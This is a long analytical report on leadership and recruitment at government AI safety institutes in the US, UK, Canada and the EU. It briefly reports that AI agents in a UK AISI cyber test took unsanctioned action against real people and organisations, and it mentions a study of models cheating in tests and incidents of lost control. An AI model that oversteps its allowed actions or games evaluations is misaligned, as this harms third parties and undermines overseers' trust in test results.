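The timing was very bad for someone from Anthropic because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the two sides went to court. Other parts of the government still wanted the company's technology, and Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos.

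Mitchell broke the news on 23 April in the Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, reporting that the department had selected Fall instead while Burns was still going through onboarding. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The department's formal statement was entirely about Fall, whom it praised for scientific leadership.

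The Washington Post gave a harsher account the next day. According to MeriTalk's summary of it, officials asked Burns to resign as director, and he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also says the White House intervened, four days into his tenure, and attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Anthropic.

These accounts differ less than they seem to about whether Burns had started, since almost anyone four days into a federal job is still being onboarded. If the Post is right that he was asked to resign, he had probably started, because it makes little sense to ask someone to resign from a post he does not yet hold. The Daily Signal first wrote that Burns would leave CAISI, then corrected the story. The Associated Press later wrote, in the article that ABC News carried, that the department had hired and then fired a director within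 days. That adds some weight to the Post's version, though later articles may just repeat it.

The accounts of who made the decision can also be reconciled, because the White House could have objected and left the department to carry it out. It is odd that the White House supposedly "realised" where Burns had worked, since he had listed Anthropic on a public profile and his work there was presumably a large part of why the department wanted him. Either Commerce never cleared the choice with the White House, or someone at the White House approved it and someone more powerful did not. In both cases, the department selected him and he then failed at a step outside the formal chain of command.

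The one-year rule on former employers would have been awkward for a director from Anthropic, because his centre tested the company's models while the government was fighting it in court. That is a possible defence of the decision, but the department must have known about the problem when it chose him. The rule would also have restricted someone who had just left OpenAI or Google DeepMind, whereas the reported objection was only to Anthropic.

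Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, wrote to Lutnick about the case in August. Khanna (2026) described Burns as a respected researcher and said many people blamed the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. He asked for the specific justification. The department's earlier explanation, that it had chosen another direction, gives no specific reason.

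For other scientists at frontier labs, the financial risk may matter more than the politics. If Burns gave up Anthropic equity for the job, he did so for only a few days in office. Divestment could remove his financial interest in Anthropic, but he would still be a former employee.

### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

Political officials find a career like Fall's easier to assess. He had held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked on defence programmes in the White House science office before directing the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. He then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He knew how to run large scientific programmes and had no career ties to a frontier lab.

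Fall had less power than his title suggested. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos and Fable, its most advanced models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the technology days earlier and that Fall received a briefing on its capabilities. According to the same report, the evaluations had little effect on the outcome. Wiles and Bessent pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Baasch argued for terms friendlier to industry.

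The centre's tests did have some influence. When the department lifted the controls, Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). The public learned of the researchers' opinion from Anthropic because the administration had by then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

That instruction drew criticism from the president's own party. In a letter, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Budd, 2026). He addressed it to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied in Lutnick, which suggests he thought the decision was theirs. Budd also described a June executive order that gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, but not CAISI, the job of building a classified process for testing the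 hacking abilities of AI models.

The ban on publishing was not complete. In July NIST's website carried a preliminary assessment by CAISI and UK AISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which Khanna quotes in his letter complaining about the centre's silence. The administration may have been more willing to release findings about a Chinese competitor. However, Khanna says that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which it was supposed to research and, as appropriate, publish on under Trump's AI Action Plan.

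Fall resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary, and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Three months earlier, the department had announced Fall as "the next Director" without calling him interim. The search for a successor seems to have begun before he left, which is consistent with both the official explanation and a decision to replace him.

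Khanna wrote that public reporting indicated the White House had ousted Fall as well as Burns. His sources do not support the claim about Fall. One is a Wall Street Journal report from 9 June, almost six weeks before Fall resigned, and another is the Transformer article, which describes Fall as still in charge. Without better evidence, the safest conclusion is that Fall resigned for reasons that are not public.

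Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* counted three testing chiefs lost in about a year but named only Fall and Burns. If the third was Kelly, a Biden appointee who left soon after the change of president, the period was closer to a year and a half. The administration's record is bad even without her, because it lost two directors in three months.

Raman became acting director three weeks after joining the government, while continuing to run NIST. ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026), a bulletin from the American standards body, reports that he was dean of engineering at Purdue University and researched atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. The Senate had confirmed him in May, and he took office on 30 June.

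In July the department expected to announce a permanent director in the coming weeks. It still had none sixteen weeks later, and it appears not to have appointed one by early December 2026.

### Closer to the White House

Reuters, again relaying The Information, reported in October that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. Nobody disclosed the three officials' names. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy across government, so the centre might have to answer to him too.

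Former officials told the Associated Press in November about informal reporting to a White House office. This arrangement may be a first step towards the move, or a substitute for it. It also leaves scientists unsure whose instructions to follow if the head of NIST and a White House official disagree.

Critics fear that political officials could alter or suppress test results to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make these decisions. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. But the order to stop publishing makes the fear harder to dismiss, because outsiders cannot compare the testers' findings with what the government says or does.

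Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the president. That is plausible, because CAISI's problem during the Anthropic dispute was that decision-makers paid little attention to its tests. Closeness to power has been one of UK AISI's attractions.

The two institutes differ in what they offer scientists besides that access. UK AISI still publishes some of its research, and Transformer notes that documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with recent models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. A senior researcher might happily give up some independence to brief a president, but would find that harder to accept if the job also came with a ban on publishing, a vacant director's post and a supervisor who could change with the next reshuffle.

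The effect on recruitment can only be inferred so far. No CAISI team was hiring at the end of September, so there were few applications to lose, and a problem would probably appear first as resignations. Technical recruits might also reasonably wonder whether White House officials would influence the decision to keep them after their trial year.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would make CAISI more secure by establishing it in law and raising its funding to $20 million, a third more than it has now. Transformer suggests that the added stability might attract talent. It probably would attract researchers who worry that a future administration will close the centre. It would do less to attract a director, because a president could still replace the director.

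### Whether lab experience helps a candidate

Only two of the six leaders, Christiano and Burns, had worked at a frontier lab. Burns lasted less than a week in government, whereas the OpenAI Foundation described Christiano's work at CAISI as spanning two administrations when he joined its board in September 2026. The foundation wrote as if he still worked at CAISI, but Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described that work as past.

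Burns and Christiano differed in more than their backgrounds at Anthropic and OpenAI, so their cases don't establish that an OpenAI background is acceptable and an Anthropic one is not. Burns came straight from his company, while Christiano had founded a non-profit after leaving OpenAI. Burns was to run the centre, whereas Christiano held a technical post that drew less attention after the initial dispute. Christiano also joined under a president who had no quarrel with either company. Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered, though press accounts of Burns's removal do point to his employer.

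Lab experience clearly did not disqualify Christiano or Burns at the Commerce Department, and under both presidents it was probably a reason to choose them. NIST staff reportedly disliked Christiano's intellectual connections, and the White House reportedly disliked Burns's former employer; neither objection was about technical ability. The staff could only threaten to leave, while the White House could overrule the department.

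Coming from outside the labs did not secure a leader's position either. Kelly left with the change of administration, and Fall, who had served in Trump's first administration, left within three months. The names of candidates whom the department rejected or who declined are not public, so outsiders cannot compare how often candidates from labs and from elsewhere are appointed. Still, a frontier lab researcher offered the job of directing CAISI now has good reason to ask for the White House's agreement before resigning, because Burns's case suggests that the department's offer alone is not enough.

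## Institutes that borrow scientific leaders from universities and research bodies

A professor who leads public AI research on loan risks less than Burns did, because they can return to their old job. UK AISI borrowed Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield in this way, and the Intergovernmental Personnel Act would let CAISI do the same. Canada went further and had a national research organisation run much of its institute's research, under two professors who kept their university posts. The European Union advertised for its own scientist and took more than two years to appoint one, a professor from Oxford.

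### Canada's research programme at CIFAR

The Canadian government created its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its abbreviation is CAISI, the same as the American centre's. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing for the minister, describes how three bodies share the work. An office in the ministry handles policy and foreign partners. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which governments and private donors support, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council, a federal research body, works on projects that the government chooses. CIFAR's programme has C$27 million, just over half the total, according to Lowey's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (2025).

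CIFAR named the programme's two co-directors on 12 December 2024, a month after the launch (Brooks, 2024, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*). Nicolas Papernot is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who studies the privacy and security of machine learning. Catherine Régis is a law professor at the University of Montréal who works on AI governance and human rights. Both already held research chairs in CIFAR's own AI programme, so CIFAR knew their work and neither had to leave a university, which probably explains why they were appointed so quickly.

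The announcement didn't include the co-directors' pay or hours. Their main duties are to provide scientific leadership and to chair a research council that sets priorities and decides which projects to fund. According to CIFAR, the council meets monthly by video and its members receive a small annual honorarium. This is a much lighter job than Geoffrey Irving's at UK AISI, and there is no sign that the co-directors manage a team of testers.

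They have also had more stable jobs than CAISI's directors. Both kept their posts through a change of prime minister in Canada and were still there in January 2026, when they introduced CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026). A minister would probably find it harder to remove a professor appointed by an outside body than to remove a ministry official.

The programme announced ten research grants in June 2025 and two larger projects that November, one on fake evidence in the courts and the other on AI models' bias against dialects. The National Research Council had started 13 projects of its own, including work on detecting deepfakes and the risks of autonomous agents. The institute also took part in joint tests with other countries, contributing Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a multilingual evaluation of models. In July 2025 it agreed a C$1 million partnership with UK AISI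 to fund alignment research, and the two governments renewed their wider partnership on AI security in October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026)).

This is a reasonable output for about C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of UK AISI's budget. But most of it is academic research, and the briefing mentions no test of a frontier lab's model before release. The co-directors also said in early 2025 that the programme would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside the longer-term possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A minister could not use a grant programme to find out within a week how dangerous a new model was.

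### The EU AI Office's lead scientific adviser

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act on companies that make general-purpose models. When the Commission announced the office on 29 May 2024, it put Lucilla Sioli, an EU official since 1997, in charge and planned to have a scientific adviser (Euronews, 2024). By mid-June only two senior posts were vacant, the scientific adviser and the head of the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office*, 2024). The Commission could fill the other posts with its own officials, but these two required knowledge that few officials had.

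The Commission first looked inside the EU institutions for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel objected in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, arguing that an official with the right credentials would be hard to find and that the office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser. They were right about the first point. The Commission found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser*, and took applications from 15 November to 13 December 2024.

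The adviser would lead the office's scientific approach to general-purpose AI, develop benchmarks and testing procedures with the safety unit, and advise on particular frontier models. The European Commission's *Objava slobodnog radnog mjesta glavnog znanstvenog savjetnika* (2024), the Croatian version of the vacancy notice, advertised a four-year contract in Brussels with a possible two-year extension. Candidates needed a doctorate or equivalent, at least ten years in AI or a related field, and a substantial publication record. Experience of building large frontier systems was helpful but not required. The successful candidate would have to declare any interests that could compromise their independence and be able to get a security clearance from their home country.

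Two formal conditions probably excluded more good candidates than the scientific ones did. Applicants needed 15 years of professional experience after their first degree, and a doctorate could count for at most three of those years. Somebody who graduated in 2010 was therefore too junior, however important their research. UK AISI typically asks for five years. Applicants also had to be citizens of an EU country. Kroet (2025) wrote in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the Commission would merely prefer a European, but the notice allowed no exceptions. The Commission had reason to be careful about nationality, because in 2023 it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist, and she withdrew after a backlash that included criticism from the French president.

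The post was at grade AD 13, near the top of the EU's scale for administrators. *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2024) estimated the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or €162,000 to €180,000 a year. UK AISI's usual maximum of £145,000 is about €167,000 at an assumed €1.15 to the pound, so the two salaries were similar. A professor might well earn more by taking the EU job, while a research lead at a frontier lab would face roughly the same pay cut as at UK AISI.

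In May 2025 an official told Kroet that the office had received dozens of applications, but the search was still under way. The rules for general-purpose models took effect that August without an adviser in place. In December, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit now had a head but the adviser's post was still empty. The Commission announced Alessandro Abate's appointment as adviser around 2 August 2026, the day the office gained its enforcement powers. That was 26 months after it announced the office and more than 20 months after it opened the post to outsiders.

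The Commission has not explained the delay. A shortage of eligible scientists may be one reason, but it can't be the only one, because the safety unit waited about 18 months for a head and then got someone with two decades of experience in digital policy. Slow procedures probably contributed.

As in London, the AI Office found junior researchers more easily than a senior one, and the long vacancy hurt junior recruitment less than Petropoulos and Reddel had feared. In the months after Anthropic announced Mythos, the office had more than 40 people in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Its lead of AI safety, Friederike Grosse-Holz, had worked at UK AISI, according to a conference biography (CPDP's *Friederike Grosse-Holz*).

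### How far the EU has borrowed Alessandro Abate

Abate is Professor of Verification and Control at Oxford. His field uses mathematical methods to check that a system, such as an autonomous vehicle, stays within set limits. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists earlier research at Stanford University and SRI International and a post at TU Delft, but no work at a frontier lab. He is an expert in judging whether evidence of safety is sound, though he may know less about how companies train their largest models than a recruit from OpenAI would.

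It is unclear how much of his time Abate gives the AI Office. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* still describes him as a professor there and does not mention leave or working hours. The Commission's announcement gives no grade or contract length, so he may not be on the terms the Commission advertised in 2024. If he is, he has a four-year job in Brussels, and Oxford has presumably given him leave. If he divides his week between the two, the EU spent two years looking for a full-time scientist and hired a part-time one, who could hardly do everything in the vacancy notice.

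The EU has also borrowed 59 other experts for its Scientific Panel, which has 60 members including Abate. The panel advises the office on how to test and classify models and can alert it to serious risks. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers. Most members are academics. They serve renewable 24-month terms and publish declarations of interest. The panel's nationality rule is looser than the one for the adviser's job, which excluded non-EU citizens, so its members include Miles Brundage, an American, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian.

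The panel responds fairly quickly for a body of its size. In October it held a special meeting about incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, and on 23 November it met again, for the first time in person (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). But a panel that meets a few times a year can't run a testing programme. There is also a small doubt about its independence. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page still listed Abate as a member in November, three months after his appointment to the office that the panel advises, though the list may have been out of date.

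### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia

Three Asian governments also built their institutes on existing organisations. Japan opened one in February 2024 inside its Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body, and recruited the first director, Akiko Murakami, from the insurer Sompo Japan. South Korea put its institute in a state-funded electronics laboratory in November 2024 and chose Kim Myung-joo, a professor at Seoul Women's University, to lead it. Singapore gave the task to a Nanyang Technological University research centre that Lam Kwok Yan, a professor there, already led. Australia announced an institute only in November 2025, within its industry department.

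There seems to be little public information in English about these leaders' pay, their hours, or how long the searches took. Their institutes contribute to joint work. Singapore led the multilingual tests with Britain, and Australia shares responsibility with Canada for the international network's research on AI-generated content. These contributions are too little evidence to judge whether the scientific leaders have enough time or influence, so a comparison of the models has to rely mainly on Canada and the EU.

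### Full-time and borrowed leaders compared

| | Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI | EU lead scientific adviser | Canadian co-directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous or continuing employer | Google DeepMind (previous) | University of Oxford | Universities of Toronto and Montréal (continuing) |
| Time for the institute | Apparently full-time | Not public | Alongside a professorship |
| Pay | Not public; usually up to £145,000 for senior technical staff | About €162,000 to €180,000 at the advertised grade | Not public |
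| From the institute's launch to the appointment | About three months, and two more before he started | About 26 months | About one month |
| Main work | Research strategy and safety research | Scientific advice, testing methods | Choosing and guiding outside research |
| Institute's access to models | Voluntary agreements with companies | Legal power to demand access since August 2026 | Agreements with companies, including Cohere |

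Saving a salary is a poor reason to borrow a scientist, because a full-time research leader at £145,000 costs about 0.2 percent of UK AISI's annual budget. Canada spends less mainly because it does not employ a large testing staff. As a result, it can't test many models quickly, though it supports research that a testing institute might neglect.

Borrowing is not reliably faster either. Canada was quick because CIFAR could choose from people it already funded. The EU also ended up with a professor, but took far longer than Britain took to recruit Irving from a leading lab. The candidate pool and the number of formal conditions seem to affect speed more than whether the person keeps another job.

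Borrowing a leader from a university or research body changes the conflicts of interest more than it removes them. Professors rarely have shares in AI labs to sell, but a borrowed leader still has an employer, and universities take money from AI companies. In Canada, the people who award grants come from the same small community as the applicants, so council members would need to stay out of decisions about their own colleagues. CIFAR also accepts corporate donations, which could become a problem if the research were about a donor's products. The EU requires both its adviser and its panel to declare their interests, which at least lets outsiders look for such ties.

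Access to models depends much more on the institute's powers and relationships than on where its scientists come from. The EU's AI Office can now demand access to a model for evaluation and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has these powers. But the AI Office's power to evaluate models may not include a right to see them before release. In April 2026 UK AISI tested Mythos early by agreement with Anthropic, and the EU did not. Anyone can download open-weight models, so access to them is not an obstacle. The Commission's Joint Research Centre and the EU's cybersecurity agency were testing Chinese open-weight models in October (Stanciuc, *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, 2026).

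The Joint Research Centre may be the EU's most useful existing source of scientists. It has published work on the weaknesses of AI benchmarks and, with the AI Office, a paper in *Science* on how much testing an AI system's risks justify (European Commission). A research body like this keeps its staff and methods when an adviser's post is empty. Abate has been in office for only four months, which is too short to judge his influence.

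The strongest argument for a full-time leader is that the daily work of testing requires quick judgements about doubtful results. A scientist who comes in once a month can't make them, and one who comes in two days a week would struggle to, which may be why UK AISI wanted its research directors in the office at least three days a week. Setting priorities, choosing grants and reviewing methods take less time, and a professor with an active research group may do them better than someone who has left research.

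Canada seems content with an arm's-length approach. In September 2026 its AI minister, Evan Solomon, promoted a C$150 million investment in Bengio's own efforts to build safer AI (Global News' *Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety, minister says*). That is three times the five-year funding the government gave its safety institute.

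## Departures and the effect on labs, universities and non-profits

In February 2024, UK AISI invited applications from researchers who wanted to work with Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield, Jade Leung and Yarin Gal. Less than three years later, only Summerfield still seems to have the job he had then. At CAISI, Elizabeth Kelly has left and Paul Christiano probably has too. These departures also matter to labs, universities and non-profits, because a government that hires a research lead takes one from them and may have to take another when that person leaves.

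### How long the leaders stayed

| Person | Senior post | Time at the institute | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Research director, UK AISI | From September 2023; had left by November 2026 | Kept his Oxford post while at the institute |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK AISI | October 2023 to September 2026 | Vice-chair of UK AISI; part-time fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution |
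| Chris Summerfield | Research director, UK AISI | From January 2024 | Apparently still in post; also a professor at Oxford |
| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, UK AISI | April 2024 to mid-2026 | Resolution, a new non-profit; adviser to UK AISI |
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, CAISI | February 2024 to February 2025 | Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, CAISI | April 2024 to at least July 2026 | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |

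Gal's dates are the least certain. UK AISI still named him in a 2025 advertisement among the research directors who would coach new managers. In June 2026 it presented Irving and Summerfield as its scientific leaders and didn't mention Gal, so he may have left by then. In November the institute described him as a former research director on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

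Irving, Leung and Summerfield each stayed for more than two years, longer than the 12 months that UK AISI asks of a research director. Christiano stayed about as long, but none of CAISI's directors has stayed more than about a year.

Irving cited his family when he left, and the Cabinet Office said Leung was stepping back from two full-time jobs because of "personal circumstances". People who leave on good terms often give reasons that embarrass nobody, but Irving's was quite specific, since he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area. If both reasons are complete, higher pay might not have kept either of them, though a job based in California might have kept Irving.

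None of the British leaders who left is known to have gone to a frontier lab, which is mildly reassuring given the worry that testers go easy on future employers. However, Kelly joined one, and Christiano now helps oversee another, OpenAI, through the non-profit that controls it. Six people are too few to show a pattern.

*AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (UKTN, 2024) reports that Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of UK AISI's founders, resigned in August 2024. He had been the only frontier AI researcher in the technology department when Ian Hogarth arrived. By the time he left, the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, so it could absorb the loss of one person far more easily than in 2023.

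### Who replaced Irving

Irving announced his departure in *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote some time between the Mythos tests in April 2026 and the launch of his new organisation in June. He had mixed feelings about leaving, called the institute his favourite job so far and promised to remain an adviser. He also told experienced research directors, "I would love for you to come and do my job!"

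When he took the job, he spent about 80 percent of his time on safety cases and the rest on broader advice on subjects such as the statistics of evaluations and forecasts of AI progress. By the end he spent 20 percent on alignment and 80 percent advising most of the institute's research teams. His successor therefore needs to know enough to be useful to specialists in several fields, which is harder to find than the ability to run one team.

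In June 2026, AISI advertised for a *Chief Research Officer*, at £230,000 to £240,000 a year, to lead the institute with the director. The officer would set the technical direction, answer personally for the scientific results, and advise ministers and the national security services. Candidates needed a significant body of original research in frontier AI and the ability to build an organisation. The timing and duties suggest that the post succeeds Irving's and carries more authority, although the institute did not describe it as his old job under a new title.

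The £230,000 salary is well above £145,000, the institute's usual maximum for technical staff. At $1.33 to the pound, it is about $306,000, more than NIST can pay even under its special authority for critical experts. The British pension contribution would add £66,631 a year. A lab research lead on $976,000 would still lose about $1.34 million in salary over two years, compared with $1.56 million at £145,000. The higher salary might matter more to a professor or the head of a non-profit.

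Shortlisted candidates also had to do a fireside chat, a take-home task and an exercise with staff before the final interview. The institute expected the person it hired to stay for at least a year, but this was not binding.

The post appears to be unfilled, with no public sign of an appointment by early December 2026. UK AISI had published no blog post about a new chief scientist or chief research officer by 26 October. In November, its careers page listed a "Former Chief Scientist" but no successor, and at the end of that month de Zoete and Burnikell sent the letter to the prime minister as the institute's directors. The institute may have chosen someone who is still working out a notice period.

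Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant who used to lead the technical teams, can fill part of the gap, but the advertisement called for a substantial research record, the kind that persuades scientists at a lab. The institute has not named a new chief technology officer since Leung stepped back.

The institute kept working despite the vacancies, and published more than a dozen posts between July and late October, including the Kimi K3 assessment and a study of how models cheat in its tests. Much of that research presumably began while Irving and Leung were there, so the effect of their leaving could take longer to show. The institute also had to explain an incident in which AI agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A chief scientist would have been particularly useful then, because someone had to judge the technical evidence and defend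 that judgement to ministers and the labs.

### Resolution and its founders

Irving's new organisation launched as Sequent in June 2026 and later renamed itself Resolution. Its founders want better grounds for trusting a very capable AI system than its good behaviour in tests. Developers can observe a model during training and in staged evaluations, but they also need to know how it will behave on large, long real-world tasks that nobody can fully test in advance. Resolution plans to study this through mathematical theory and experiments, with AI systems doing much of the research. The founders acknowledge that each of their approaches could fail.

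Three of the seven founders, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, came from UK AISI. The other four, Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi, came from Timaeus, a non-profit that uses a mathematical theory of learning to study what happens inside neural networks as they train. Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct Timaeus's research. More researchers from both organisations joined them. The main office is in Berkeley, and some staff work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

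The founders planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million. They got more money than that almost immediately. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a grant of $108 million, plus another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, called the grant "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026), which dates the announcement to July.

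If Resolution receives the whole amount, it will have nearly twice UK AISI's annual budget to spend on a smaller staff. Getting from a first conversation to a confirmed grant took six weeks. The founders promise pay well above what universities and non-profits normally offer, though without the equity a lab would give. UK AISI now has to compete for research leads with a well-funded non-profit as well as with labs, and the non-profit can offer many of the same attractions as UK AISI, including a public mission and freedom from product work.

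The two organisations are competing quite directly for research leaders. Resolution intends to hire a handful of research directors who will report to Irving and have wide control over their own topics, teams and hiring. Irving invited much the same people to take over his job in London. He may sincerely want both organisations to succeed, but a research director who accepts one offer is unlikely to have much time for the other.

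The founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers who could help found new organisations already made it hard for donors to spend their money, and added, "We may contribute to this shortage by attempting to recruit the same people." They also had no immediate plans to hire researchers who still needed substantial mentoring, so they might reduce opportunities for people early in their careers. They asked for ideas for creating more openings for young researchers, such as posts resembling a university postdoc.

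Five researchers later formed a team at Resolution on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how a reasoning system can understand itself and the world it is part of. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the group will recruit other experienced people first, and interns and junior researchers later. The five already worked in an established research tradition, so Resolution may have made existing researchers more productive by bringing them together, but it has not yet trained new ones. Hiring junior researchers soon would improve that record.

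Resolution's independence might justify some of the loss to other employers. The founders considered joining a lab, where they would have had better access to models, but they thought labs' safety teams had settled on too few approaches. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the new organisation in *Import AI 461* for both its research and its freedom to speak out. His approval carries some weight because Anthropic might otherwise have hired some of the people at Resolution.

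### What became of the alignment team

Resolution recruited from UK AISI's alignment team. Pfau and Holness-Tofts were the best-known departures. The founders said that more of the team would join them, but there is no public count of how many people left or stayed.

The alignment team appears to have survived in some form. On its grants page in August, the AI Security Institute still promised applicants help from the team, though that text may have been out of date. In October the institute had one vacancy under "Alignment", for someone to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. That work existed before Irving left. An April listing, *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, described a team that would develop threat models with national security officials.

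Modelling threats is rather different from the mathematical research on overseeing advanced AI that Irving's colleagues took to Resolution. The institute may have moved another group under the alignment heading, or broadened the work of what remained of the original group. It was also hiring an engineer or scientist for an alignment red team, which tests whether models act against their users' intentions. UK AISI therefore still studies alignment, but it has probably lost much of its ability to invent new alignment methods.

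### The Alignment Project

The alignment team's largest contribution to research elsewhere was the Alignment Project, an international fund that UK AISI launched in July 2025. It started with more than £15 million, which Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called a meaningful addition to the field's funding. Governments, companies and charities later increased the total to £27 million.

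AISI received more than 800 applications for alignment research grants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and chose 60 in February 2026. The winners worked in eight countries, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The average grant was about £450,000, enough to pay several junior researchers for a year or two.

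Some of the money went to senior people from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's behaviour, and they are applying their methods to the control of AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable. If these professors keep working on alignment after the grant ends, the field will gain research leads without taking them from an existing safety team. Another grant went to Yoshua Bengio's non-profit LawZero, which already worked on safety, so it supports an existing leader.

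OpenAI's contribution shows why it is hard to credit the fund with everything it paid for. The company gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), enough for about 12 average-sized grants. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would pay for more of the projects that experts had already vetted, so UK AISI's reviewers made it easier for a lab to support outside researchers. But OpenAI and the other donors might have given the same money to alignment research through someone else.

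In February the institute expected to open a second round of grants that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* had closed to applications, and the institute thought it probably would not run a similar programme in 2026, though it still planned other academic grants. Holness-Tofts had led the fund's strategy and operations, according to *Alex Holness-Tofts*, a profile on the site of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His departure and Irving's probably made a second round harder to organise. The government also abolished the institute's parent department in July, which alone could have delayed a grant programme. The institute has not said why it changed its plans.

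### Counting research leads

When a research lead changes jobs, one organisation gains what another loses, and the total number of leads stays the same. The total changes only when people start or stop leading research:

Net new leads = juniors who become leads + leads who come from other fields + leads whom grants keep in the work − leads who stop

Someone who fits two of the categories counts only once. For example, an economist who starts leading alignment research because of a grant is one new lead. The institute also gets credit only for people who would not have become or remained leads without it. A promising scientist at UK AISI might have got a team just as quickly at Google DeepMind.

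| Step in the Irving case | Effect on the total | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Irving moves from Google DeepMind to UK AISI | None | He took about four months off between the jobs |
| DeepMind fills his place | One more if it promotes a junior; none if it hires an existing lead or leaves the post empty | Unknown |
| Junior staff learn to lead at UK AISI | One more for each who would not have become a lead elsewhere | Some run teams; their number is unknown |
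| The Alignment Project funds 60 projects | One more for each new lead it creates or existing lead it keeps in the work | Some grantees came from other fields; the total is unknown |
| Irving moves to Resolution | None | He leads research there and still advises UK AISI |
| UK AISI fills his place | One more if it promotes a junior; none if it hires an existing lead or leaves the post empty | Apparently unfilled |

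The vacancies Irving left may have mattered more than his moves. If DeepMind replaced him by promoting a capable member of his team, it gained a new lead sooner than it otherwise would have. If it hired someone from a university, the university then had its own vacancy to fill. This chain of vacancies ends when an organisation promotes a junior, brings in someone from another field or gives up on filling the post. Irving doesn't say what happened to his old team, so his account isn't enough to work out the effect of the vacancies.

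The Alignment Project's grants could easily outweigh everything else. If one in 20 of its 60 projects produced a lead whom the field would otherwise have lacked, it would have added three. That is probably close to the full-time equivalent of the four leaders UK AISI took from labs and universities by April 2024, since two of them kept their university posts. But the grants would have added nobody if every grantee would have found other money for the same work.

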